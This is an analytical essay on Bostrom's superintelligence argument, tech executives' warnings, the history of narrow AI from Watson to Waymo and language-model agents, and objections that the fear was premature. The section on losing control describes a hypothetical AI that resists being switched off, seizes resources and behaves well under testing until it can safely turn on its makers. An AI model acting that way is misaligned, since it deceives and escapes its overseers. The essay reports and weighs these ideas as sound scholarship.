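None of the five steps includes a date. In an August 2014 interview with Miles, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Bostrom discussed what people might do if superintelligence did not arrive until the second half of the century. One of his ideas was to use genetic selection to produce cleverer researchers, who would then have time to work on the problem. Someone who thought the machines were a century away could accept all five steps, so the common complaint that the executives were worrying too early is not an objection to the argument itself.

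### Room above the human level

Bostrom starts from the fact that people dominate other animals because of their brains, not their muscles or teeth. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) added that human brain power is not a fixed constant like the speed of light. The book, as quoted on the site organism.earth, describes humans as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". It would be a remarkable coincidence if the first species clever enough to build computers had also reached the upper limit of cleverness. A machine would not have to be conscious to surpass people. Muehlhauser and Bostrom say it would only have to be better at steering the future towards its goals.

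Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, accept that superintelligence is possible and perhaps imminent, but deny that this shows how much to worry about it. They point out that a group of friends could spend an hour thinking up ways for humanity to die out, and that most of these would deserve little worry even if no law of physics ruled them out. They add that engineers who come closer to building a superintelligence may discover physical obstacles unknown today.

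The first step is only that superintelligence is possible, so the objection applies mainly to people who stop there. The unknown obstacle would also have to lie just above human ability to be much comfort, because brains already show that matter can do what people do.

### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, as people can do things that chimpanzees cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

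Speed and quality correspond roughly to Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity. Bostrom was once stricter about groups, and his 1990s essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Adding people is also a poor substitute for speed in some jobs. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

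Wozniak's fear that computers would push slow managers out of companies requires only speed. A machine no wiser than an average manager could do this if it made each decision in a second. It is less clear which kind of superintelligence Gates feared. He expected machines to take over many jobs decades before their intelligence was "strong enough" to worry him. They would presumably be fast and numerous by then, so his worry was most likely about the quality of their intelligence. He never said so, though, and Bostrom thought each of the three kinds could eventually create the other two.

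The second step of the argument rests on the book's list of advantages that machines could have over people, which AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Signals travel along nerves at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can exchange them at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second. People can hold only four or five items in mind at once, and a machine could have a far larger working memory. A program can be copied with everything it has learned, while babies inherit none of their parents' knowledge. Bostrom imagined a billion copies pooling their experience, so that each knew whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour. He noted that the copies would have to store their memories in a standard format, which the first digital imitations of human brains would not do.

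### A year of thought in under an hour

Speed is the one advantage that is easy to calculate. Bostrom writes that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor takes about two billion steps a second, ten million times as many. But a machine might need many steps to do the work of one firing, so it would not necessarily think ten million times faster. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, allows a thousand consecutive steps for each firing, which would still make the machine 10,000 times as fast.

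A mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one would get through a year of thought in about 53 minutes. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from the book in which Bostrom says that such a mind could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. He adds that a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet. That is a little too long, since a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would feel like an hour and a quarter.

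The teacup also shows what is wrong with multiplying everything by 10,000. However fast the mind runs, the cup takes just as long to fall. Most jobs contain something like this, such as cells that have to grow or customers who have to reply. Suppose that a share *s* of a job consists of waiting for the outside world and that the rest runs *k* times faster. If the job used to take one unit of time, the waiting still takes *s* and the rest now takes (1 − *s*)/*k*. The total gain is therefore

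1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

As *k* grows, the second term shrinks towards nothing and the gain approaches 1/*s*. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole machine. With *k* at 10,000, the results are:

| Share of the job spent waiting | Total gain | Time for a job that takes a person a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 times | 53 minutes |
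| 0.1% | about 909 times | about 10 hours |
| 1% | about 99 times | under 4 days |
| 10% | just under 10 times | about 37 days |
| 50% | just under 2 times | about 6 months |

If a chemist's project takes nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for cell cultures, a machine that thinks much faster would save almost all of the nine months, but the project would still take at least a month. Making the machine a million times faster would hardly shorten it further.

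This seriously limits the speed argument, but a tenfold gain would still fit a decade of research into a year. The share of time spent waiting could also shrink, because a fast thinker could plan its experiments well enough to need fewer of them, or run many at once. Some work, including much of mathematics and programming, involves little waiting.

Waiting for people is a special case because an employer can remove this delay. A purchasing program that decides in a second and then waits two days for a supplier's manager saves very little time until the supplier installs a program too. As machines get faster, waiting for slow humans takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so the formula supports Wozniak's fear about companies more than it weakens it.

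A better objection to the second step is that although a single neuron is slow, billions of them work at the same time. Bostrom conceded in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers, and that only the best supercomputers came within the range of plausible estimates for it. On those figures, a machine that imitated a brain would have needed one of the largest computers in the world to keep up with a person. To run 10,000 times faster, it would have needed 10,000 times as much computing power, which would take about 27 years to achieve if power doubled every two years. Bostrom replied that hardware was improving rapidly and that its physical limits were far above the brain's. That is a good reason to expect very fast minds eventually, but a weak reason to expect the first human-level machine to be 10,000 times faster than its makers.

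### Machines that improve machines

The third step is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that the change might be sudden even without it. If the software for general intelligence is very hard to write, computers will keep getting cheaper while researchers work on it. When the software works, there will be enough spare hardware to run a huge number of copies, and machine minds could soon outnumber people. They call this a "computing overhang".

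Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose each machine designs a successor that works twice as fast, and the first design takes a year. If every design requires the same amount of work, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and the whole series fits into two years. If each design instead requires three times as much work as the last, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, and there is no explosion even though every machine is faster than the one before.

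Human science gives some reason to expect the second pattern. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, the commenter PhilGoetz complained that Bostrom had not addressed the question. Europe in 1700 had fewer than 200 million people and only a few intellectuals, yet it had Newton. The world may now have a thousand times as many trained composers as it had in the eighteenth century, but it does not have a thousand Mozarts. He had counted significant advances in four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He thought the number of scientists had probably grown by about as much, so the extra scientists had added almost nothing.

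Other readers disagreed about the cause. PhilGoetz blamed organisation, arguing that scientists can read only so many papers, so most new work goes unnoticed. Another commenter thought that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A third had seen this happen in his own field, the study of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were simple and won a Nobel Prize. A few years later, publishing a paper meant stacking several flawless sheets, wiring them in exact positions and destroying the material underneath. He also doubted the apparent implication of PhilGoetz's figures that a scientific community as small as that of the 1700s could keep up today's rate of progress.

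The outcome for machines depends heavily on who is right. If the trouble is that scientists cannot keep up with one another's work, a billion copies that share their memories might avoid it. If discoveries really do get harder, the copies will run into the same difficulty as people. The evidence is thin, since PhilGoetz did not post his data in the thread, and lists of famous advances partly measure fame. But the objection is sound on a limited point, that a machine's ability to improve machines does not guarantee explosive improvement.

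### Ability without good aims

The fourth step, the most philosophical and probably the most misunderstood, is what Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the *orthogonality thesis*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could use that skill to cure diseases, count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thinks goals like the last two would be easier to build into a machine than human values, because they are simpler to state.

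He allows a few exceptions. A system with very little intelligence might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent goal of becoming unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom disputes the common expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine will work out what is right and then do it. Wozniak's change of heart in June 2015 rested partly on this hope. Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He will accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid a slight pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be excellent at planning. In the same way, even if there are moral truths that would motivate any fully rational being, a machine could lack whatever it takes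 to grasp them and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

This reply works, but it establishes less than readers of the book often assume. In a footnote, Bostrom says that his thesis concerns what is logically possible. It doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy, and it doesn't show which goals are likely. Engineers try to build systems that do what people want, rather than picking at random from all possible minds. Bostrom accepts that the designers' intentions might be a good guide to a machine's behaviour if the designers were competent enough, and that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. The thesis removes one reason for confidence, the idea that intelligence alone will make a machine moral, but people who expect machines to have bad aims still need to argue that designers will fail.

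Part of that argument is that goals are hard to put into words. Miles asked Bostrom whether programmers could simply tell a machine to make people happy. Bostrom replied that they would have to define happiness, and that if they defined it as pleasure, the machine might put electrodes into everyone's brain.

### How people could lose control

Bostrom argues that even a goal as ridiculous as making paperclips could make a machine dangerous, because some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. He calls this the *instrumental convergence thesis*. A machine can usually achieve more if it continues to exist, if nobody changes its goal, and if it gains intelligence, better technology and more resources. It therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it places no value on its own survival, and it has a use for the materials and energy that people need. The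 draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* remarks that Bostrom urges humility about what goals a superintelligence would have, but not about how it would pursue them.

Miles suggested a modest goal of 100 paperclips a day for ten days. Bostrom said that the machine would try to maximise the probability that it had made exactly the right number. It could count the clips again, build a better counting device, perhaps one the size of a planet, and get rid of people who might interrupt. His 2012 paper adds a condition that he did not mention to Miles. Endless checking makes sense only if the machine gives up nothing that matters to it by checking and has nothing better to do. A designer could try to penalise the machine for effort, so that it stopped after the second count. This looks promising, but the penalty is another goal that someone must specify correctly.

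Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue against relying on the obvious precaution of keeping the machine in a sealed test environment until it has proved safe. People would have to outwit something more ingenious than themselves, and even if one team succeeded, less careful teams would soon follow. Bostrom's book gives a more disturbing objection, in a passage reproduced in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In his scenario, cleverer software makes cars and drones safer for years, so everyone concludes that cleverer means safer. A general AI then behaves well in its tests, and its makers release it. But a machine with bad aims and enough intelligence would also behave well while it was weak, because bad behaviour would get it shut down. Bostrom calls the moment when it no longer needs to pretend the *treacherous turn*.

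Bostrom claims that tests on a machine too weak to get away with misbehaving reveal little about what it will do when it can. He does not claim that a well-behaved machine is probably deceiving its makers. Sceptics have reason to be suspicious of his argument, since it is hard to refute by observing machines that behave well. In 2014 no system was capable enough to test it.

Bostrom is less sure of his argument when there are several superintelligences. He admits in the 2012 paper that powerful rivals would complicate a machine's reasons for seizing resources, in ways nobody fully understands. That leaves room for Altman's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. But Bostrom told Miles that competition has its own danger. An owner could copy a digital mind in a minute, so the number of digital workers might grow until their pay barely covered the cost of running them, and people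 could no longer earn a living. He thought controlling a superintelligence was "extremely difficult" but not impossible, and guessed that perhaps six people in the world were working on it full time.

### What the executives repeated

Hawking and his co-authors stated the first step in their *Independent* article, but the executives mostly took it for granted. Gates came closest to stating the second step at Boao. According to Emerj, he started from the "general purpose learning algorithm" that people have in their heads, then described the brain as a slow computer with little memory.

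The third step was the most popular. Hawking, Musk and Altman all spoke of machines that improve themselves, and so did Wozniak at a business forum in Sydney in 2015. According to CIO Australia's *Self-programming machines next phase of computer science*, he said that the turning point would come when machines could "program themselves", because they could then improve themselves faster than people could. Wozniak, who had warned about machines that think faster, also said that doing a trillion things a second does not amount to having a method for solving a problem. None of the four dealt with the possibility that each improvement might be harder than the last.

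Musk repeated the fourth step with his example of a spam filter that kills people, and Altman did so with his indifferent machine. Gates touched on it when he spoke of conflicting goals. The executives seldom explained how an indifferent machine's need for resources and its reasons to avoid being switched off make it dangerous. Altman came closest with his comparison to hand-washing. Musk preferred demons and the *Terminator*, which suggest malice, although Bostrom's argument requires none. At Boao he made a better comparison, to nuclear research, which CSER quotes: "Releasing the energy is easy; containing that energy safely is very difficult."

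Gates was impatient with people who dismissed the danger. Tegmark (2015), in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, reported that he asked, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Many of them had heard the conclusion from a famous person but had never heard the argument for it.

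## The narrower aim: computers that help with particular tasks

Bostrom's argument concerns a machine that can do almost any intellectual work. Most computer companies of the 2010s said they were building more modest systems that would help people and leave them in charge. Examples included software that turned speech into text, suggested a cancer treatment or kept a car in its lane.

In 1962 the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, proposed machines that would "augment" human intellect, while other researchers were trying to build machines that could work without it. Markoff (2015), in *Our Masters, Slaves or Partners?*, thought the tension between the two aims was becoming more visible. He saw no evidence that machines were about to think like people, but he expected that they would soon imitate much of what people do.

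The case for the narrower aim is that engineers can measure and reduce a program's mistakes when it has a particular task. A program that transcribes speech gets each word right or wrong, so its makers can count the wrong words, change something and count again. If a person also checks the transcript, the remaining mistakes do less harm. Nobody can count mistakes this way for a machine whose task is to be intelligent. A transcription program also has no means of redesigning itself and no use for extra resources, so a company could improve it for decades without getting any closer to the machine that Bostrom feared.

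### Speech and image recognition

This reasoning worked best for recognising speech and pictures. A speech recogniser of the mid-2010s cut a recording into slices a hundredth of a second long, and a neural network estimated which speech sound each slice belonged to. A second model, trained to predict which words tend to follow one another, then selected the most likely sentence. It could select "recognise speech" over "wreck a nice beach", though the two sound almost the same.

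In October 2016 Microsoft reported that its system got 5.9% of the words wrong in a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, about as many as the professional transcribers the company had hired. In the ImageNet contest, the winning error rate kept falling after 2012 and reached 3.6% in 2015. The researcher Andrej Karpathy had tested himself on 1,500 of the pictures and got about 5% wrong. The contest was hard for people partly because it included about 120 breeds of dog.

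A program with a low average error rate can still fail often for some groups of people. At Davos in January 2017, Joichi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, described a face-recognition system that failed on dark faces. In the World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Designed to Augment Human Ability and Opportunity* (2017), he blamed a lack of diversity among the engineers. A year later the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but one was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and a colleague tested the same companies' programs again, all three had improved, and Microsoft had cut its error rate for darker-skinned women from 20.8% to 1.5%. Because the programs had a particular task, researchers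 could define and count their mistakes, and engineers could then reduce them.

Both abilities became ordinary features of phones, used for dictation and for finding old photographs.

### Voice assistants

Apple released Siri in 2011, and Microsoft's Cortana and Amazon's Alexa followed in 2014. Their makers wanted to let people get things done by speaking. When someone asked Alexa to set a timer for ten minutes, the speaker detected its name and sent the recording to a data centre. One program turned the sound into text. Another matched the text to a request on a list that engineers had prepared, in this case "set a timer", and picked out the detail it needed, "ten minutes". An ordinary program then ran the timer. If the request matched nothing on the list, the assistant played an apology or searched the web.

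Companies made their assistants more capable mostly by adding tasks they could do. By 2019 outside developers had written more than 100,000 "skills" for Alexa, and Amazon had sold over 100 million devices with Alexa. In 2018 the investment firm Loup Ventures asked several assistants the same 800 questions. Google's answered 86% correctly, Siri 79%, Alexa 61% and Cortana 52%. A year later Siri had reached 83% and Alexa 80%.

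These products were popular, but even an assistant with 100,000 skills could not handle a request that nobody had foreseen. Microsoft withdrew the Cortana app in 2023, and in 2025 Amazon began replacing the old Alexa with a version based on large language models.

### Watson and "augmented intelligence"

IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, avoided the term "artificial intelligence" when describing the narrower aim. "We say cognitive, not AI, because we are augmenting intelligence," TechRepublic quoted her as saying in January 2017. She complained, according to Murphy in *Ginni Rometty CEO, IBM*, that there was "so much fear mongering about AI". Rometty said that if she had to use the initials, she would have preferred them to stand for "augmented intelligence".

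In IBM's *Guiding ethics principles for the Cognitive Era*, which Rometty presented at Davos that month, the company promised to keep its systems under human control and predicted that they would "not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". Zillman (2017), in *At Davos, IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Downplays Fears of a Robot Takeover*, noted that Rometty promoted Watson's vast abilities and calmed people's fears of losing their jobs to it in the same interviews.

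IBM had a commercial reason to talk this way, because doctors were unlikely to want to buy a machine meant to replace them. HealthTech (2017) reported that Rometty called Watson the doctor's "aid" and "colleague". She was much less modest about how widely it would help, forecasting in Business Insider's *The CEO of IBM just made a jaw-dropping prediction* that a system like Watson would one day inform every decision people make.

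The best-known medical product was Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT published in Scientific American, described how it worked. Hospital staff entered a patient's details, and the program showed its preferred treatment in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red. It also searched medical journals for supporting articles. But the recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, who had spent years telling the program how they would treat particular kinds of patient, and not from data on patients' outcomes.

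After nearly six years of work, the program covered seven types of cancer. More than 50 hospitals had agreements to use it, and IBM's products cost $200 to $1,000 a patient. At a hospital in Florida, the reporters watched it recommend a chemotherapy that doctors had already chosen for a 73-year-old with lung cancer. One of the doctors said the articles it supplied had made him more confident, but that it had told him nothing new.

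Most studies of the program measured how often it agreed with a hospital's own doctors. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 of them and found rates from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement varied widely by location. For breast cancer, *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists 93% in India, 79% in China and 76% in Thailand, and attributes much of the disagreement to local guidelines and what patients could afford. The program's recommendations came from New York, so a high rate mainly meant that doctors elsewhere treated patients as New York doctors did.

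Scores of this kind could not show that patients did better, and IBM had run no clinical trial to find out. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, told STAT that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either. The comparison is weak because jumping without a parachute is fatal, whereas a patient can still be treated by an oncologist without Watson.

IBM's work with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston went worse. According to CIO, the centre spent $62 million, almost $40 million of it on IBM, before it put the project on hold. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* reported that the university's audit dealt with management and did not judge the science, and that IBM called the pilot a success. The project's leader, Lynda Chin, told STAT that teaching a machine to read medical records, with their abbreviations and mistakes, was "a lot harder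 than anyone thought". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio made a similar point in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (Strickland, 2019), saying that language software had improved enormously in five years but was "still incredibly worse than humans".

In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business, reportedly for more than $1 billion. The sale left out the core Watson technology, according to Ridley's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*. The business had annual revenue of about $1 billion but was reportedly losing money (SiliconANGLE, *IBM sells assets from Watson Health business to Francisco Partners*, 2022).

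Simpler programs did well at nearly the same job as Watson, whose failure is often taken as a failure of AI in general. Wu and colleagues also reviewed eight studies of programs that followed published treatment guidelines step by step. These programs agreed with doctors between 81% and 99% of the time, except for one for skin cancer, which agreed 45.1% of the time. Their task was easier because the doctors were following much the same guidelines. IBM had taken on cases with no agreed right answer, which made "error" hard to define, let alone measure.

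### Driver assistance and self-driving cars

Tesla began fitting its Model S with a forward camera and radar in October 2014, as ITS International's *Your Tesla Autopilot has arrived* (2015) reported. That same month, Musk compared developing artificial intelligence to summoning a demon. A year later Tesla released Autopilot, software that detected lane markings and surrounding traffic, then steered and adjusted the car's speed. Musk warned that the driver could not yet "abdicate responsibility", according to Top Gear, and said that truly driverless cars were a few years away.

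Leaving a person in charge was a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida drove under a lorry that was crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. American investigators found that he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he used the system. As such software gets better, its supervisor has less to do and finds it harder to keep watching.

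Google, which had started its own project in 2009, ran into this problem early. Its engineers filmed employees testing a motorway system and saw some of them napping. They gave up on shared driving and set out to build cars that needed no driver. That project became the company Waymo, whose taxis use cameras, radar, laser sensors and detailed maps of each city.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of 58. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, although the cars now drive nearly half their miles without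 a passenger.

Waymo compiles the safety figures itself, but it draws them from crash reports that it must file with the government, and outside researchers can check them. The comparison leaves out motorways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The evidence on injuries is strong, but American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough for a firm comparison of deaths.

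Tesla has moved more slowly than Musk expected: more than eleven years have passed since his 2015 estimate of a "few years". UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* reports that Tesla's taxis had covered nearly 2 million miles without a supervising driver by the end of September 2026, in parts of six metropolitan areas. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reports that in October the company set the second quarter of 2027 as its target for unsupervised driving in customers' own cars, and only within its taxi zones. The same month, Tesla stopped using the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe after German objections, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.

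Rometty treated a narrow purpose and human control as parts of the same promise, but a company can build a machine that has a narrow purpose and no human in control. Waymo's taxi can only drive, and it replaces the driver rather than assisting one.

### Both aims in the same companies

In the January 2015 Reddit session in which he expressed concern about superintelligence, Gates also described a Microsoft project called the Personal Agent. Cosmos quoted him as writing that it would "remember everything and help you go back and find things". It would also help people choose what to pay attention to, and it would work across all their devices so that they no longer had to search through separate applications. Microsoft had not announced the project, and 5G Technology World reported that it was unclear whether it was related to Cortana.

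Gates's position was consistent, since he placed the danger decades later. But his example shows how hard it is to limit a helper to a narrow task. To decide which of a person's messages matters most, a program has to handle invoices, school timetables, family quarrels and anything else people write about. Microsoft released no product in the 2010s that fitted the description. In a later blog post quoted by BroBible, Gates was still writing that advances in AI "will enable the creation of a personal agent".

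His old company was also divided. The Week pointed out that Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, had said only days before the Reddit session that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risk.

Google funded both aims. DeepMind's founders wanted to "solve intelligence", while the parent company earned its money from search and advertising. In 2016 DeepMind reported that its software had cut the energy Google used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. Google's managers could use savings like these to justify funding the laboratory, whatever they thought of its larger ambition.

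### Why AlphaGo could only play Go

DeepMind's most famous success came in March 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and there are too many possible games for a computer to search them all. DeepMind first trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the human move 57% of the time. The network then improved by playing against versions of itself. DeepMind trained a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo used the first network to pick moves to consider and the second to evaluate the resulting positions.

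These networks took only a description of a Go board as input, and produced either a score for each of its 361 points or an estimate of who was winning. The program could not play chess, because it had no way to represent a bishop, or explain its moves, because it had no way to use words. Lee could do both, as well as unrelated tasks such as driving.

DeepMind made the method more general the following year. Its program AlphaZero, given only the rules, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and beat the strongest existing program at each. The researchers still trained a separate network for each game, as they had for the Atari games.

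Later research suggested that even the skill at Go was narrower than it looked. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a freely available program built on similar principles and stronger than any human champion. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones while drawing its replies elsewhere, a plan that would not fool a decent human player. Another program had found the weakness, but Pelrine played without help.

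People who pointed to AlphaGo as a sign that general machines were near had to assume that someone would find a way around this narrowness. Adding more single-task programs would not solve the problem, because a system containing AlphaGo, Siri and a cat detector could still do only three things.

### From predicting text to doing many tasks

The way around it came from a seemingly dull task, predicting how a piece of text continues. A language model is a neural network that does this. During training, it receives the beginning of a passage and gives a probability for every word or part of a word that might come next. The training works as it does for photographs of cats, except that the label is the word that actually comes next.

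Some continuations of a text are easy to predict from grammar alone, but others require other skills. If a web page gives a menu in French and then in English, a network that has learned some French will predict the English half better. Being able to add helps it predict the total at the bottom of a receipt. Nobody has to specify translation or arithmetic as a task, because the text already contains examples of both and training favors anything that reduces the prediction error.

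OpenAI's GPT-2, released in stages during 2019, gave an early sign that this could work. The largest version had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on about 8 million web pages. To make it summarise an article, the researchers added "TL;DR:" at the end, which web users write before a summary and which stands for "too long; didn't read". The output resembled a summary, but by the researchers' own measure it was barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. The model also answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. For a useful product in 2019, a narrow system was still the better choice.

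The next model, GPT-3, was more than a hundred times larger. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers showed that it could pick up a task from a few examples typed before the question, without further training. Although no one had programmed it to add, it added three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time and five-digit numbers about 9% of the time.

Companies then made these models useful in three ways. First, they trained the models on people's ratings of their answers, so that the models followed instructions instead of just continuing the text. This led to ChatGPT in November 2022. Second, from 2024 they trained the models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. AlphaGo had learned in a similar way from won and lost games. Third, they connected the models to tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a few lines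 of code, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text. The model continues from there, often for hundreds of steps.

A system that works in this way is called an agent. By 2026 one agent could look up suppliers' prices, put them in a spreadsheet, draft a letter in Spanish and then repair a fault in the company's website. Gates's personal agent had become a plausible product. Wu and colleagues' review provides some evidence of the same change in medicine. Alongside the 26 studies of Watson for Oncology, it covers 15 that used language models, mostly versions of ChatGPT, to recommend cancer treatments, although nobody had built ChatGPT for oncology. These studies had only 10 to 171 patients each, so they are better evidence of how widely the models can be used than of how well they perform.

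### Whether this amounts to general thinking

The language models drew heavily on methods and equipment built up through work on narrow tasks. Their basic design, the transformer, came from Google researchers who were trying to improve machine translation in 2017, and the image contests had helped persuade companies to invest in neural networks and the chips to run them. But no one produced a general system by joining finished narrow products together.

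In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, argued that companies could cover every kind of intellectual work with a growing collection of specialised services, including services that create new ones, without ever needing a single machine with goals of its own. So far, companies have mostly instead trained one broad model at great expense and then adapted it to law, medicine or customer service. Drexler's arrangement remains possible, since a company can still limit what each copy of a model may do, but the owner now has to choose to impose those limits, whereas AlphaGo was limited by how it was built.

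Whether the broad models think in a general way is harder to settle. Sceptics argue that the models were trained on examples of nearly everything people write about, so their range of abilities may reflect a vast memory and some skill at recombining its contents. This objection was strong against GPT-3, whose trouble with longer sums suggested that it had not really learned how to add. The objection is somewhat weaker now that newer models have improved on problems written after their training ended. But no one can fully inspect what a model has learned, and the same model may complete a difficult proof and then make a mistake that a child would notice.

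A new employee gets better at a job over months, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so an agent has to rely on notes and records of earlier work, which it can misread. Agents also lag behind people at physical work, and companies still train special systems for driving. People who define general intelligence as competence across most office work could reasonably say that the agents of 2026 are close to it or have reached it, but those who also require learning on the job, or the ability to clean an unfamiliar kitchen, could reasonably disagree.

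The companies of the 2010s were right that their own products, such as Siri, would never turn into a superintelligence. But a well-defined task with measurable error can produce more than a narrow machine, as predicting the next word has shown. IBM still gives augmenting human intelligence as the purpose of AI in its statement of principles, and like other companies it now sells agents.

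## The objection that the fear was premature

Most AI researchers of the mid-2010s thought the executives were worrying too soon. Markoff (2016) reported in the *New York Times* that most researchers still discounted the idea of an intelligence explosion. Few said it was impossible, but the usual objection was that nobody knew how to build a machine that could out-think people.

### The complexity brake

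The best-known argument of this sort predates the executives' warnings. In October 2011 Paul Allen, who founded Microsoft with Gates, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published an article in *MIT Technology Review* called "The Singularity Isn't Near", a jab at the title of Kurzweil's book. They thought machines might one day surpass human abilities, but that this would be "a very long time coming", according to the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*.

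Fast computers are useless without the right software, and Allen and Greaves thought nobody could write that software without a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They thought such understanding gets harder to extend as it grows, because each new discovery about a natural system calls for more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the *complexity brake*. Their example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), was that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons. Neuroscience moves in irregular jumps, unlike chips, which had improved on a schedule for decades.

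Allen and Greaves argued that engineers could not copy a brain without understanding how it works. In a comparison that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeated, they said that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together. They thought the same problem would slow attempts to write an intelligent program from scratch.

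Within days, Kurzweil (2011) replied in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen did not seem to have read the book. The human genome, once compressed, comes to about 50 million bytes, and Kurzweil estimated that half of this concerns the brain. His main argument was that this is far too little to specify trillions of connections one by one, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns, and scientists need to understand only those patterns. This makes the task smaller but does not show that it is easy, since a short set of instructions can still be hard to decipher. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, disputed the premise that scientists must understand the brain, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand.

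Cannon was right that engineers could skip understanding, but they did it by training language models on text rather than by scanning. They still understand only a little of what goes on inside these models. The premise that broad abilities require a deep science of thought looks much weaker than it did in 2011. Allen and Greaves's forecast is still open, because they were disputing Kurzweil's date of 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* makes the fair criticism that "slow" and "far" cannot settle a date unless someone measures both.

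The writer Ramez Naam applied a similar idea to machines that design machines. In a passage quoted by the essayist Gwern, he supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure comes from the square root of 2, about 1.41, which is roughly 70% of 2. But the calculation assumes that the team can only build a mind as intelligent as itself, and in the example it has built one twice as intelligent.

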